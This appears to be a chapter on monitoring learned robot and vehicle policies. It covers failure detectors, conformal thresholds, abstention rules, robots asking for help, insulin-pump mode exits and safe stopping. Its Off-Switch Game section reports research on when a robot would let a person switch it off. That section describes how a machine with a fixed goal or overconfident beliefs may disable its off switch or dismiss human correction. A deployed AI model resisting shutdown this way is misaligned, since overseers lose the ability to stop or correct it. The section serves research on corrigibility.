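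One of the checks uses only a clock. The network had trained on images taken at 9 a.m., and it effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The monitor therefore permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. Time of day is an imperfect proxy for the shadow, because the monitor also blocks operation on overcast afternoons, when there is no shadow. The 2:30 cutoff also looks slightly too late, because He and Schumann report that performance dropped after 2 p.m.

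Grip is harder to measure in advance. At 40 km/h, a bus needs about 9 metres to brake to a stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 31 metres if the coefficient is 0.2, as it might be on packed snow. The bus can estimate grip by comparing the speed of its wheels with its speed over the ground, but only when it brakes or accelerates hard enough for the wheels to slip a little. The estimate applies only to the road already under the wheels. To anticipate a patch of ice 30 metres ahead, the bus has to rely on indirect evidence such as air temperature or reports from other vehicles.

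### Lack of progress

Some failures look normal at every moment. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes simulated robot arms that kept trying the same unsuccessful grasp, settled into a fixed pose, or made large movements that achieved nothing. A monitor can detect such failures by comparing the robot's progress with a schedule.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear formula that uses the policy's internal features to estimate how much of a task remains. Fitting it requires only successful runs, because the fraction remaining at time *t* in a run of length *T* is 1 − t/T. If successful runs average 40 seconds, half the task should remain after 20 seconds. If the formula gives 80% at that point, the robot is 30 percentage points behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm if its threshold is below 30 points.

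Checking a robot's progress against a schedule does little to detect accidents that don't delay the task. The method did poorly on a coffee-bean pouring task, where a spill may occupy only a small part of the image. A robot that correctly waits at a red light also makes no progress, so the schedule has to allow for legitimate pauses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses separate detectors for erratic movement and lack of progress, and notes that these two categories may not cover every failure.

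### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers already produce something that looks like a measure of certainty. Suppose the delivery robot's network gives each image of a pedestrian signal a number *z*, positive for green and negative for red, and converts it into a probability of green:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A *z* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 3 gives 95% and 6 gives 99.8%. Training adjusts the network until *z* is on the correct side of zero for the red and green examples, but it does little to constrain *z* for images unlike any example. In the simplest classifier, *z* grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary between red and green, so a strange image far on the green side gets a higher probability of being green than a typical green light does. Many deep networks behave similarly, because they are made of linear pieces and the outermost pieces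 extend without limit.

A network whose only possible outputs are red and green must divide 100% between them, even when the picture shows a shampoo advertisement. The percentages only compare the two outputs with each other, so one can be high even when both are wrong.

*SAFE* (2025) tested whether a model's confidence in its own outputs could be used to detect failures on a real robot arm. The arm ran a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The test used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. The confidence-based scores got between 46% and 54% on tasks that the researchers had held back, so they were practically useless on those tasks. The experiment did not isolate the cause of the poor results.

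### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Whatever the score measures, the monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Split conformal calibration sets this threshold from past cases without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. It is called "split" because the engineer keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data.

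Suppose the delivery robot has made 20 successful crossings that played no part in training. For each one, an engineer records the highest score the monitor produced and sorts the results:

12, 15, 17, 18, 21, 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33, 36, 38, 41, 45, 49, 58, 74

The engineer wants at most 10% of successful crossings to set off an alarm. If the next successful crossing is exchangeable with these 20, meaning that every order of the 21 scores is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. Ignoring ties, the chance that it is no higher than the *k*-th smallest of the old scores is k/21. With *n* old scores and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the engineer therefore needs the smallest *k* for which k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α:

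k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Here (20 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.9, so *k* is 19 and the threshold is the 19th score, 58. The monitor raises an alarm above 58, and the expected false-alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. Without the correction, the engineer would take 90% of 20 and choose the 18th score, 49, which would raise the expected rate to 3/21, or 14.3%.

A lower false-alarm rate requires more data. For a 1% rate, the formula sets the threshold at the 21st of 20 scores, which doesn't exist. The engineer would need at least 99 successful crossings for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. If Starship's 2,700 robots each made 50 successful crossings a day, as assumed earlier, a 10% rate would mean up to 13,500 false alarms a day across the fleet.

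A new successful case is guaranteed to stay at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α if it is exchangeable with the calibration cases. This probability is an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a poor threshold. With 20 independent scores, about 7% of sets would give a true false-alarm rate above 20%. The probability is also an average over conditions. If 80% of crossings are dry and 3% of those set off an alarm, while 38% of the wet ones do, the overall rate is still 10%.

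The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it, and would catch about 10% of failures.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift, a difference between the calibration conditions and the machine's current conditions, breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee depends on. Suppose rain adds 20 to every score in the list. The threshold is still 58, so the five crossings that scored above 38 in dry weather now set off alarms, raising the false-alarm rate to about 25%. A shift can also lower the scores, for example if darkness removes most of the detail from the images, and the monitor may then miss real failures.

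Xu and colleagues saw the first effect on a real robot. They calibrated monitors on successful runs in familiar conditions, then changed the conditions. In one task, the robot had to fold a towel that was now crumpled and had a blue spatula beside it. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. Most of the monitors then raised too many false alarms, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Even when the robot finished the job, it often moved slowly or jerkily, which raised the monitors' scores. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a robot entering new conditions has no such runs yet.

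*SAFE* had the same difficulty with new tasks. The detector's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare for the shift by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real arm running one policy, their method raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half of those runs failed, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. With another policy, their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for an alarm on every run. Varied calibration data helped with both policies, but with the first the monitor was still poor by this measure.

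### False alarms per check and per hour

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the monitor will raise an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. To average one in 100 hours, the chance per check would have to be about 0.00003%.

Real hazards are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the monitor is right on 99.99% of its checks. Suppose the robot meets one hazard every 100 hours and the monitor catches 95% of them. In that time it also raises 360 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 380 is real.

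False alarms tend to come in bursts, because a reflection that causes one in one image usually causes another in the next. A designer can treat a burst as one alarm, or require several high scores in a row before raising any. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) takes the second approach, so one noisy image can't set off the alarm. He and Schumann likewise tolerate short lapses in most of their checks. Requiring several high scores also delays real alarms. At ten images a second, waiting for three images instead of one adds 0.2 seconds, during which a van at 50 km/h travels almost three metres.

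Calibrating on whole runs is better, as in the crossing example, which used each crossing's highest score. Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* use a related method, with a threshold that changes during a run and that a successful run should stay below throughout. The false-alarm rate then applies to a complete task, which is the rate an operator needs to know.

### Experiments with learned robot policies

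Xu and colleagues trained their monitors only on successful runs, because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. The simulated tasks included fitting a square part onto a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. The real robot folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that set off no alarm. Guessing would score 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy an operator could expect, because they use the best of several scoring methods in each setting, and an operator would have to choose one in advance.

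*SAFE* instead learned from both successes and failures. Using a real robot arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, and held back three tasks for testing. The ROC-AUC was about 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on the held-back ones. The lower figure matters more for a general-purpose robot, because people will keep giving it new instructions.

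Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several detectors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, across six tasks. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of successful runs and recorded the share of failures it had caught by different points in the run. The two failure classifiers in the table come from *SAFE*, and the progress judge is a large vision-language model called Robometer.

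| Detector | 25% of run | 50% of run | 75% of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress formula | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| Failure classifier, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Failure classifier, recurrent network | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Progress judge, as supplied | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Progress judge, retrained on these tasks | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Even the best detector missed 23% of failures, and none caught more than 37% by the halfway point. The classifier that caught the most by the end was among the slowest at the start, so final detection rate is a poor basis for choosing a detector when a designer needs early warning.

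### Whether the warning came early enough

A warning is early enough if the time left before the harm is longer than the time needed to process the alarm and respond. A one-second warning is enough for a robot arm that brakes in 0.4 seconds, but not for a remote assistant who takes eight seconds to reply. The share of a run completed before the alarm doesn't show whether the warning was early enough, because a failure may begin at any point in the run.

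In Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm comes as the part slips from the gripper or as both arms drop the hammer. It can stop the robot from carrying on without the part, but it comes too late to prevent the drop. In *SAFE*'s tests on a real arm, alarms came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped.

The simulation results look better. Many of the alarms in *SAFE* came before the moment when a person watching the recordings would have intervened. On one benchmark, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had done almost nothing by then, so these alarms may reflect a difficult task or starting position more than a developing fault. They could still be useful, because an operator could decline the task before it began.

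Ma and colleagues marked the start of each failure by hand and trained their detector on some of those labels. At the detector's most accurate setting, its average alarm came before the average start of failure, but individual alarms may still have come far too early or too late. Its ability to separate normal from failing moments on new tasks varied widely, with a ROC-AUC of 90.5% for one policy and 63.0% for another. *ActProbe* (2026), whose detector uses only the robot's planned movements, also reports alarms before a failure becomes visible.

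Elapsed time can inflate such results. In a common simulator, a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted seconds could separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* corrects for this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length before comparing scores. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning methods, proposes that a visual monitor should outperform predictions based on elapsed time and the robot's own record of its movements. It also proposes counting warning time only after the alarm has been processed and delivered. By that standard, it found a small improvement in prediction but concluded that useful warning of the start of a failure "remains unconfirmed".

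The detectors are therefore already useful for stopping a robot that is stuck, or for calling a person to help one that keeps failing to grasp an object, since a few seconds' delay does little harm in those cases. The evidence does not show that they can reliably prevent a sudden drop or collision. Seligmann and colleagues also warn against relying on their detector alone for safety around people. A robot that works near people still needs limits that hold even when the detector raises no alarm.

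## Deciding whether to act, wait or ask

A monitor may estimate a 2% chance that the pale smear in the delivery robot's camera image is a van. To decide whether to cross, the robot also needs a decision rule that weighs the harm of a mistake against the drawbacks of holding back.

### Chow's rule

The simplest rule is for a machine that must choose one of several options or abstain, which means choosing none of them. Suppose a wrong choice costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining costs *d*. If the most likely option has probability *p* of being right, choosing it costs 1 − p on average. Choosing is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

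1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − d

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, *d* is 0.2 and the machine should act only when it is at least 80% sure. With two options, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the machine should never abstain if *d* is more than 0.5.

Under Chow's rule, a machine that reads handwritten digits, for instance, can pass a smudged digit to a clerk. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two papers by C. K. Chow, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

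The machine doesn't need to know *p* precisely, only which side of the threshold it falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *d* is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a separate penalty for abstaining on each input, which suits a robot that can pause with little harm on an empty pavement but not on a dropped kerb.

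### Unequal harms

Chow's rule in this form treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are for machines that move. Suppose an object in the lane ahead of the hospital shuttle is either an empty bag or something solid, such as a toolbox. The shuttle can drive on, brake hard, or slow gently while it collects more images. The numbers below, which rate how bad each outcome is, are invented. Braking hard for a bag is fairly bad because standing passengers may fall, as they did in Tallinn.

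| Action | Cost if it is a bag | Cost if it is solid |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 100 |
| Slow gently | 1 | 6 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the object is solid, the expected loss is 100p for driving on, 1 + 5p for slowing gently and 10 − 10p for braking hard. The bus should therefore drive on when *p* is below about 1%, which means it is about 99% sure the object is a bag, and brake hard when it is more than 60% sure the object is a toolbox. Between those values of *p*, it should slow gently.

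*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives general formulas for these two thresholds and also works backwards from a given pair of thresholds to the costs they imply. This is useful when a designer has chosen a threshold by intuition. If a robot crosses only when the chance of a vehicle is below 0.1%, its threshold implies that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a wait. The designer, the operator and the city can then debate that ratio, which is easier to discuss than a software setting.

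Getting the probabilities right is harder. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for giving up the current green signal, so it should cross when the chance of a vehicle is below 1%. If its software estimates that chance at 0.05% on a thousand wet evenings when it is really 2%, the robot will cross every time and meet about 20 vehicles.

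An engineer can choose the threshold from test results instead of relying on the reported probabilities. For each threshold, the engineer counts the errors of each type, multiplies each count by the penalty for that error and adds the results, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. For the monitor with two bell curves described earlier, if 2% of crossings involve a vehicle, the total penalty per 1,000 crossings is about 3,300 with a threshold of 40, 2,200 with 50 and 6,400 with 60, so 50 is the best of the three. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* reports that choosing thresholds from measured error rates is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has worked better on real datasets. This method requires a lot of testing when errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 crossings, an engineer needs about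 3,000 crossings without a failure.

### When another look is worth the delay

So far the robot has decided using only the information it had, but it can often get more. With a 2% chance of a vehicle and the penalties above, crossing has an average penalty of 20 and giving up the green signal has a penalty of 10, so giving it up is better. Now suppose the robot can roll sideways and take a radar reading, with a penalty of 1 for the delay. The reading is right 95% of the time, whether or not a vehicle is coming.

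In 1,000 such evenings, there is a vehicle on 20 and the road is clear on 980. The radar reports a clear road on 932 evenings and is wrong on one of them. The robot crosses on all 932 and has one collision, a loss of 1,000. It gives up on the other 68, losing 10 each time, for a total of 680. The average loss is 1.68 per evening, or 2.68 including the delay, compared with 10 for giving up at once.

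The value of an observation is the lowest expected cost without it minus the average of the lowest expected costs after each possible result:

V = minₐ E[cost of a] − E[ minₐ E[cost of a | result] ]

Here *a* stands for an action, and V is 10 − 1.68 = 8.32. Another observation is worth taking if V exceeds the loss from the delay. V can't be negative, because a machine can always ignore a result, but the loss from the delay can easily be greater than V.

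If the chance of a vehicle is 0.05%, for example, crossing immediately has an expected loss of 0.5. Even a perfect sensor could save no more than that, so looking first isn't worthwhile if it carries a penalty of 1.

Waiting for more information can also make it too late to act on it. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h on packed snow, where it needs about 31 metres to stop, and the object is 35 metres ahead. The shuttle can wait about a third of a second before braking, enough for three more images at ten a second. A fourth image might identify the object correctly, but by then the shuttle could no longer stop in time.

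A machine that considers only one more observation can give up too soon. Suppose the chance of a vehicle at the crossing is 50%. One clear radar reading lowers it to 5%, which is still too high to cross, so a single reading can't change the decision and has no value. A second clear reading lowers it to about 0.3%, and the robot should cross. Counting the delays, a plan to take a second reading whenever the first is clear has an average loss of about 8.2, compared with 10 for giving up. This assumes that the two readings err independently, which readings from one radar in the same place often don't.

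### A robot that asks when several options remain

Asking a person is another way to get information, but it uses the person's time as well as the machine's. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot should ask which one, but it shouldn't ask about every instruction.

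The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five, and the software records the probability the model gives each letter. The method scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for their errors using conformal calibration, the method used above to set a monitor's threshold. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios, marked the right option in each and recorded the probability the model had given it. From these probabilities, the method computes a cut-off that the right option will reach in a chosen share of new scenarios, such as 85%. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option at or above the cut-off. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise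 asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead. The cut-off is lower for a model that often gives the right option a low probability, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

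If the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose a wrong plan only when the right option falls below the cut-off. Planning therefore succeeds at least 85% of the time, the rate the researchers chose. They adjusted the cut-off so that this holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For a task with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to any right step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

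In simulation, a robot arm rearranged blocks and bowls following vague instructions such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target across three settings, with 200 trials per method in each. On real robots, Ren and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a set level. They tuned that level so that both methods would plan equally well. One robot sorted toy food according to preferences that the instructions only partly revealed, and another put away or threw out objects in an office kitchen.

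| Robot and method | Right plan | Task completed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking raised the share of completed tasks by 25 to 36 percentage points, and KnowNo asked less often than the simpler method with about the same success rate. Both robots still needed help in most runs, partly because the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. When they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters regardless of the options, planning success in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases. These models date from 2023. A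 better model would leave fewer options above the cut-off, but it still could not infer a preference that nobody had expressed.

The guarantee assumes that the arm can carry out whatever the model plans, but in the kitchen tests the robot had the right plan in 87% of runs and completed only 76%. The guarantee also assumes that the text description of the scene includes the relevant objects and that the person's answer is right. It counts putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl as the same failure as putting metal in a microwave, so a designer who cares about the difference needs a separate penalty or limit for the microwave.

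The 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues and in *SAFE* give another reason for caution, since their failure monitors often exceeded the chosen false-alarm rate under new conditions and tasks. KnowNo, a planner, also assumes that new scenarios resemble the calibration ones. If a household buys unfamiliar appliances or phrases instructions differently, the robot may ask too often or, worse, too rarely. More varied calibration data helped the monitors of Rajaprakash and colleagues in 2026 and might also help a planner. Labelling 400 examples for KnowNo took between 1.5 and 4 hours, so recalibrating for a new setting would be practical.

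Two practical problems remain: many robots may ask at the same time, and coding agents need to ask about unclear requirements without interrupting constantly.

### Why a robot might let a person stop it

KnowNo asks because its designers wrote a rule that makes it ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot that simply tries to do what is best for a person would leave that person able to switch it off. The paper addresses the concern that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is switched off.

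In the game, the robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot is unsure which. It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to stop it. A person who knows what they want and chooses well will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the better of the other two choices:

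E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks both signs of *U* are possible. For example, suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, because the person's decision reveals the sign of *U*. This example ignores any loss from the delay. If that loss were more than 6, acting at once would be better even with a perfect judge.

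### Error-prone people and overconfident robots

The person in the example may also make the wrong choice. If this happens with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below about 46%. A more confident robot has much less reason to wait. If it gives the good outcome a 99% chance, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it will wait only for a person who errs less than about 2% of the time.

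Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. They also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting over its next best choice is:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

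π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is its slope, which is large when the person's choices respond strongly to what is at stake. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. An uncertain robot with a discerning person has a large first term, and a confident robot with an erratic person has a large second one.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the bell curve for the robot's belief and the assumed pattern of human error are usually unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The robot must still decide from its own estimates of what the person wants and how often they err.

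Those estimates may be wrong. Suppose the true chance of the bad outcome is 30%, but the designer has programmed the robot to assume 1%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth about 6.4. If the person pressed the button, the robot would calculate an 84% chance that this was a mistake. The switch therefore loses its influence when the robot most needs correcting.

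Making every robot very unsure of its goals doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces less value when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They conclude that a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. They also acknowledge that the person in their game is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it could from them and then decide for itself.

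The person may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the game when players observe only part of the situation. Suppose the delivery robot's radar shows that the road is clear, so crossing is worth 10, but the remote assistant sees only the smear and refuses permission 30% of the time. Waiting is then worth 7 and crossing at once is worth 10, even though the assistant is behaving sensibly. Sending the radar data along with the picture could make waiting worth as much as crossing at once.

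The game therefore shows why uncertainty can lead a robot to accept being stopped, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular robot will. For a shuttle or a factory arm, an engineer can avoid this problem by wiring the stop button directly to the brakes, so that it works whatever the software has calculated.

### When a machine pauses too often

All these calculations need an estimate of the harm done by pausing, and designers may set it too low by counting only the seconds lost. People can also stop using a machine that interrupts them too much, as has happened with automated insulin pumps.

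People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much of it causes dangerously low blood glucose. The first commercial pump to adjust the dose automatically was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in September 2016. In Auto Mode, the pump uses readings from a sensor under the skin to adjust the background supply of insulin, while the user enters meals and confirms blood glucose for mealtime doses. If the pump lacks reliable data, for example because the sensor hasn't recently been calibrated against a finger-prick blood test, it delivers insulin at a conservative fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. If the user hasn't resolved the problem by then, the pump leaves Auto Mode and returns control to the user. It can also leave Auto Mode after prolonged high glucose.

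Each exit from Auto Mode is a reasonable response to doubtful data, but many users stopped using the feature. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019), Lal, Basina and colleagues followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode after three months and 33% after a year. Of the 26 who had stopped at a year, 62% blamed sensor problems, 12% difficulty getting supplies, 12% fear of low glucose, 8% a preference for injections and 8% interference with sports.

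Younger users did no better. Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020) reported in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* that 28 of 92 young people gave up Auto Mode within six months. They rated calibration, the number of alarms and the time needed to maintain the system as its worst features. According to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019), the whole group's time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth. Of the 28 who stopped, 21 also gave up the glucose sensor, so some may have quit more because of the work of wearing and maintaining a sensor than because of the exits from Auto Mode.

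The people who stopped using the device also tended to have more to gain from it. Messer and colleagues found that the odds of stopping were 2.7 times higher for each additional percentage point of HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months. A designer who tests a device only on people who manage it well will underestimate how many others will abandon it.

Dropout rates varied between studies. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reported that nearly a fifth of first-time users in another study stopped, and *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reported that 10 of 71 children did. But *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* had no dropouts, and its participants still spent 85.6% of their time in Auto Mode after a year. They had started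 with a structured programme that included a week using only the sensor. The study couldn't separate the effect of this training from the effect of selecting suitable participants, so it shows only that high dropout isn't inevitable.

Medtronic designed its next system partly to reduce exits from automatic mode. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of the system in 157 people over about three months. Participants averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode. The most common reasons for exits were the user turning the mode off and a missing calibration (0.3 a week each), followed by an expired sensor (0.2). The trial had no control group, Medtronic staff co-wrote the paper, and all participants had used a pump before, so the results probably show the system at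 its best.

Everyday use looks similar. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, which covers 4,120 users of the commercial version, reports 94.1% of time in automatic mode and 0.9 exits a week. The pump triggered 0.4 of those exits and the user 0.5. *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* also reports an average of about one exit a week, but only 85.3% of time in automatic mode. The number of exits therefore doesn't show how long people stay out after each one.

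The fairest comparison comes from FLAIR, a randomised trial in which 113 people aged 14 to 29 used each system for three months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) reports that the newer system had fewer exits and alerts than the 670G and kept people in automatic mode 86% of the time, compared with 75%. Glucose was in the target range 67% of the time with the newer system and 63% with the 670G, and below the range 2.1% of the time with both. The newer system therefore paused less without exposing people to more low glucose. Its dosing had also changed, so the trial doesn't prove that the 670G's extra exits were unnecessary, but the results show no sign that they made people safer.

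Better sensors remove some of the reasons for pausing. Boughton and Hovorka report that the 670G needs about four to six finger-prick tests a day and the 780G about four, whereas two competing systems, CamAPS FX and Control-IQ, use a factory-calibrated sensor. All 168 participants completed a six-month trial of Control-IQ, but that doesn't show that people would keep using it at home without a research team. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* offers only cautious hope that fewer people will abandon the later systems.

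## Pausing safely

Pausing is an action with its own hazards, since the delivery robot cannot safely stand still halfway across a road. Pausing also relies on sensors, brakes and battery power, which may be faulty.

Even ordinary braking can hurt people. The hospital shuttle, travelling at 40 km/h, stops in about 15 metres if it slows at 4 metres per second squared, and in about 26 metres if it slows at 2.4. Braking harder is safer for someone lying in the road but riskier for a passenger standing in the aisle.

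### From trigger to recovery

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval requirements for fully automated vehicles. It calls the stopping movement a minimal risk manoeuvre and the result a minimal risk condition, defined as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The European Commission has since amended the regulation, and the details below come from the original text.

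The vehicle must stop when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) or when a failure prevents it from driving. After an accident, it must aim to stop and reach the minimal risk condition. Passengers must also have a way to request a stop. The vehicle must stop in the "safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe, and it must warn its passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights.

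The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an onboard operator or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Until then, an operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. Because self-checks alone can be enough, a vehicle that misperceives its surroundings might clear itself to drive.

Suppose the shuttle's rain estimate reaches its limit of 2.5 mm an hour and there is a lay-by 200 metres ahead. At 40 km/h the shuttle reaches it in about 18 seconds, stops, switches on its hazard lights and alerts the dispatcher. If it set off again as soon as the estimate fell to 2.4, it might stop and start repeatedly. The designer could require the estimate to stay below 2.0 for ten minutes before the shuttle moves again.

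The two UN regulations on automated driving adopted in June 2026 (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026) use the term "mitigated risk condition". Late amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer term is more accurate because it implies only that risk is reduced, not that it is as low as possible. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a minimal risk condition is only a stable stop and need not be the least risky option.

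### Lane, shoulder or exit

The UN rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Under working-group text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The text's examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

To reach a better stopping place, the vehicle usually has to drive farther with whatever fault made it need to stop. The table compares three choices for a car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, with an exit 3 km ahead. The times for the shoulder and the exit are rough assumptions.

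| Stopping place | Driving still needed | What must still work | Main danger once stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 7 seconds | Brakes and forward sensing | A following vehicle hits the car |
| On the shoulder | 20 seconds | Also steering and sensing to the side and rear | Traffic passes close to anyone who gets out |
| Beyond the next exit | 120 seconds | Almost everything, including the map | Little, if there is somewhere to park |

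Let *r* be the chance per second that the faulty car crashes while it is still moving. Suppose the chance of a crash after stopping is 1 in 1,000 in the lane, 1 in 5,000 on the shoulder and 1 in 100,000 beyond the exit. The total risks are then approximately:

- Lane: 0.001 + 7r
- Shoulder: 0.0002 + 20r
- Exit: 0.00001 + 120r

The car should drive on to the exit when *r* is below about 1 in 530,000, stop in its lane when *r* is above about 1 in 16,000, and use the shoulder when *r* is between those values. A car that has lost one of several overlapping cameras can probably continue to the exit, while one that has lost all forward sensing should stop at once. The probabilities are invented, but any designer who writes a fixed rule such as "always use the shoulder" is assuming something about *r*, which differs from fault to fault.

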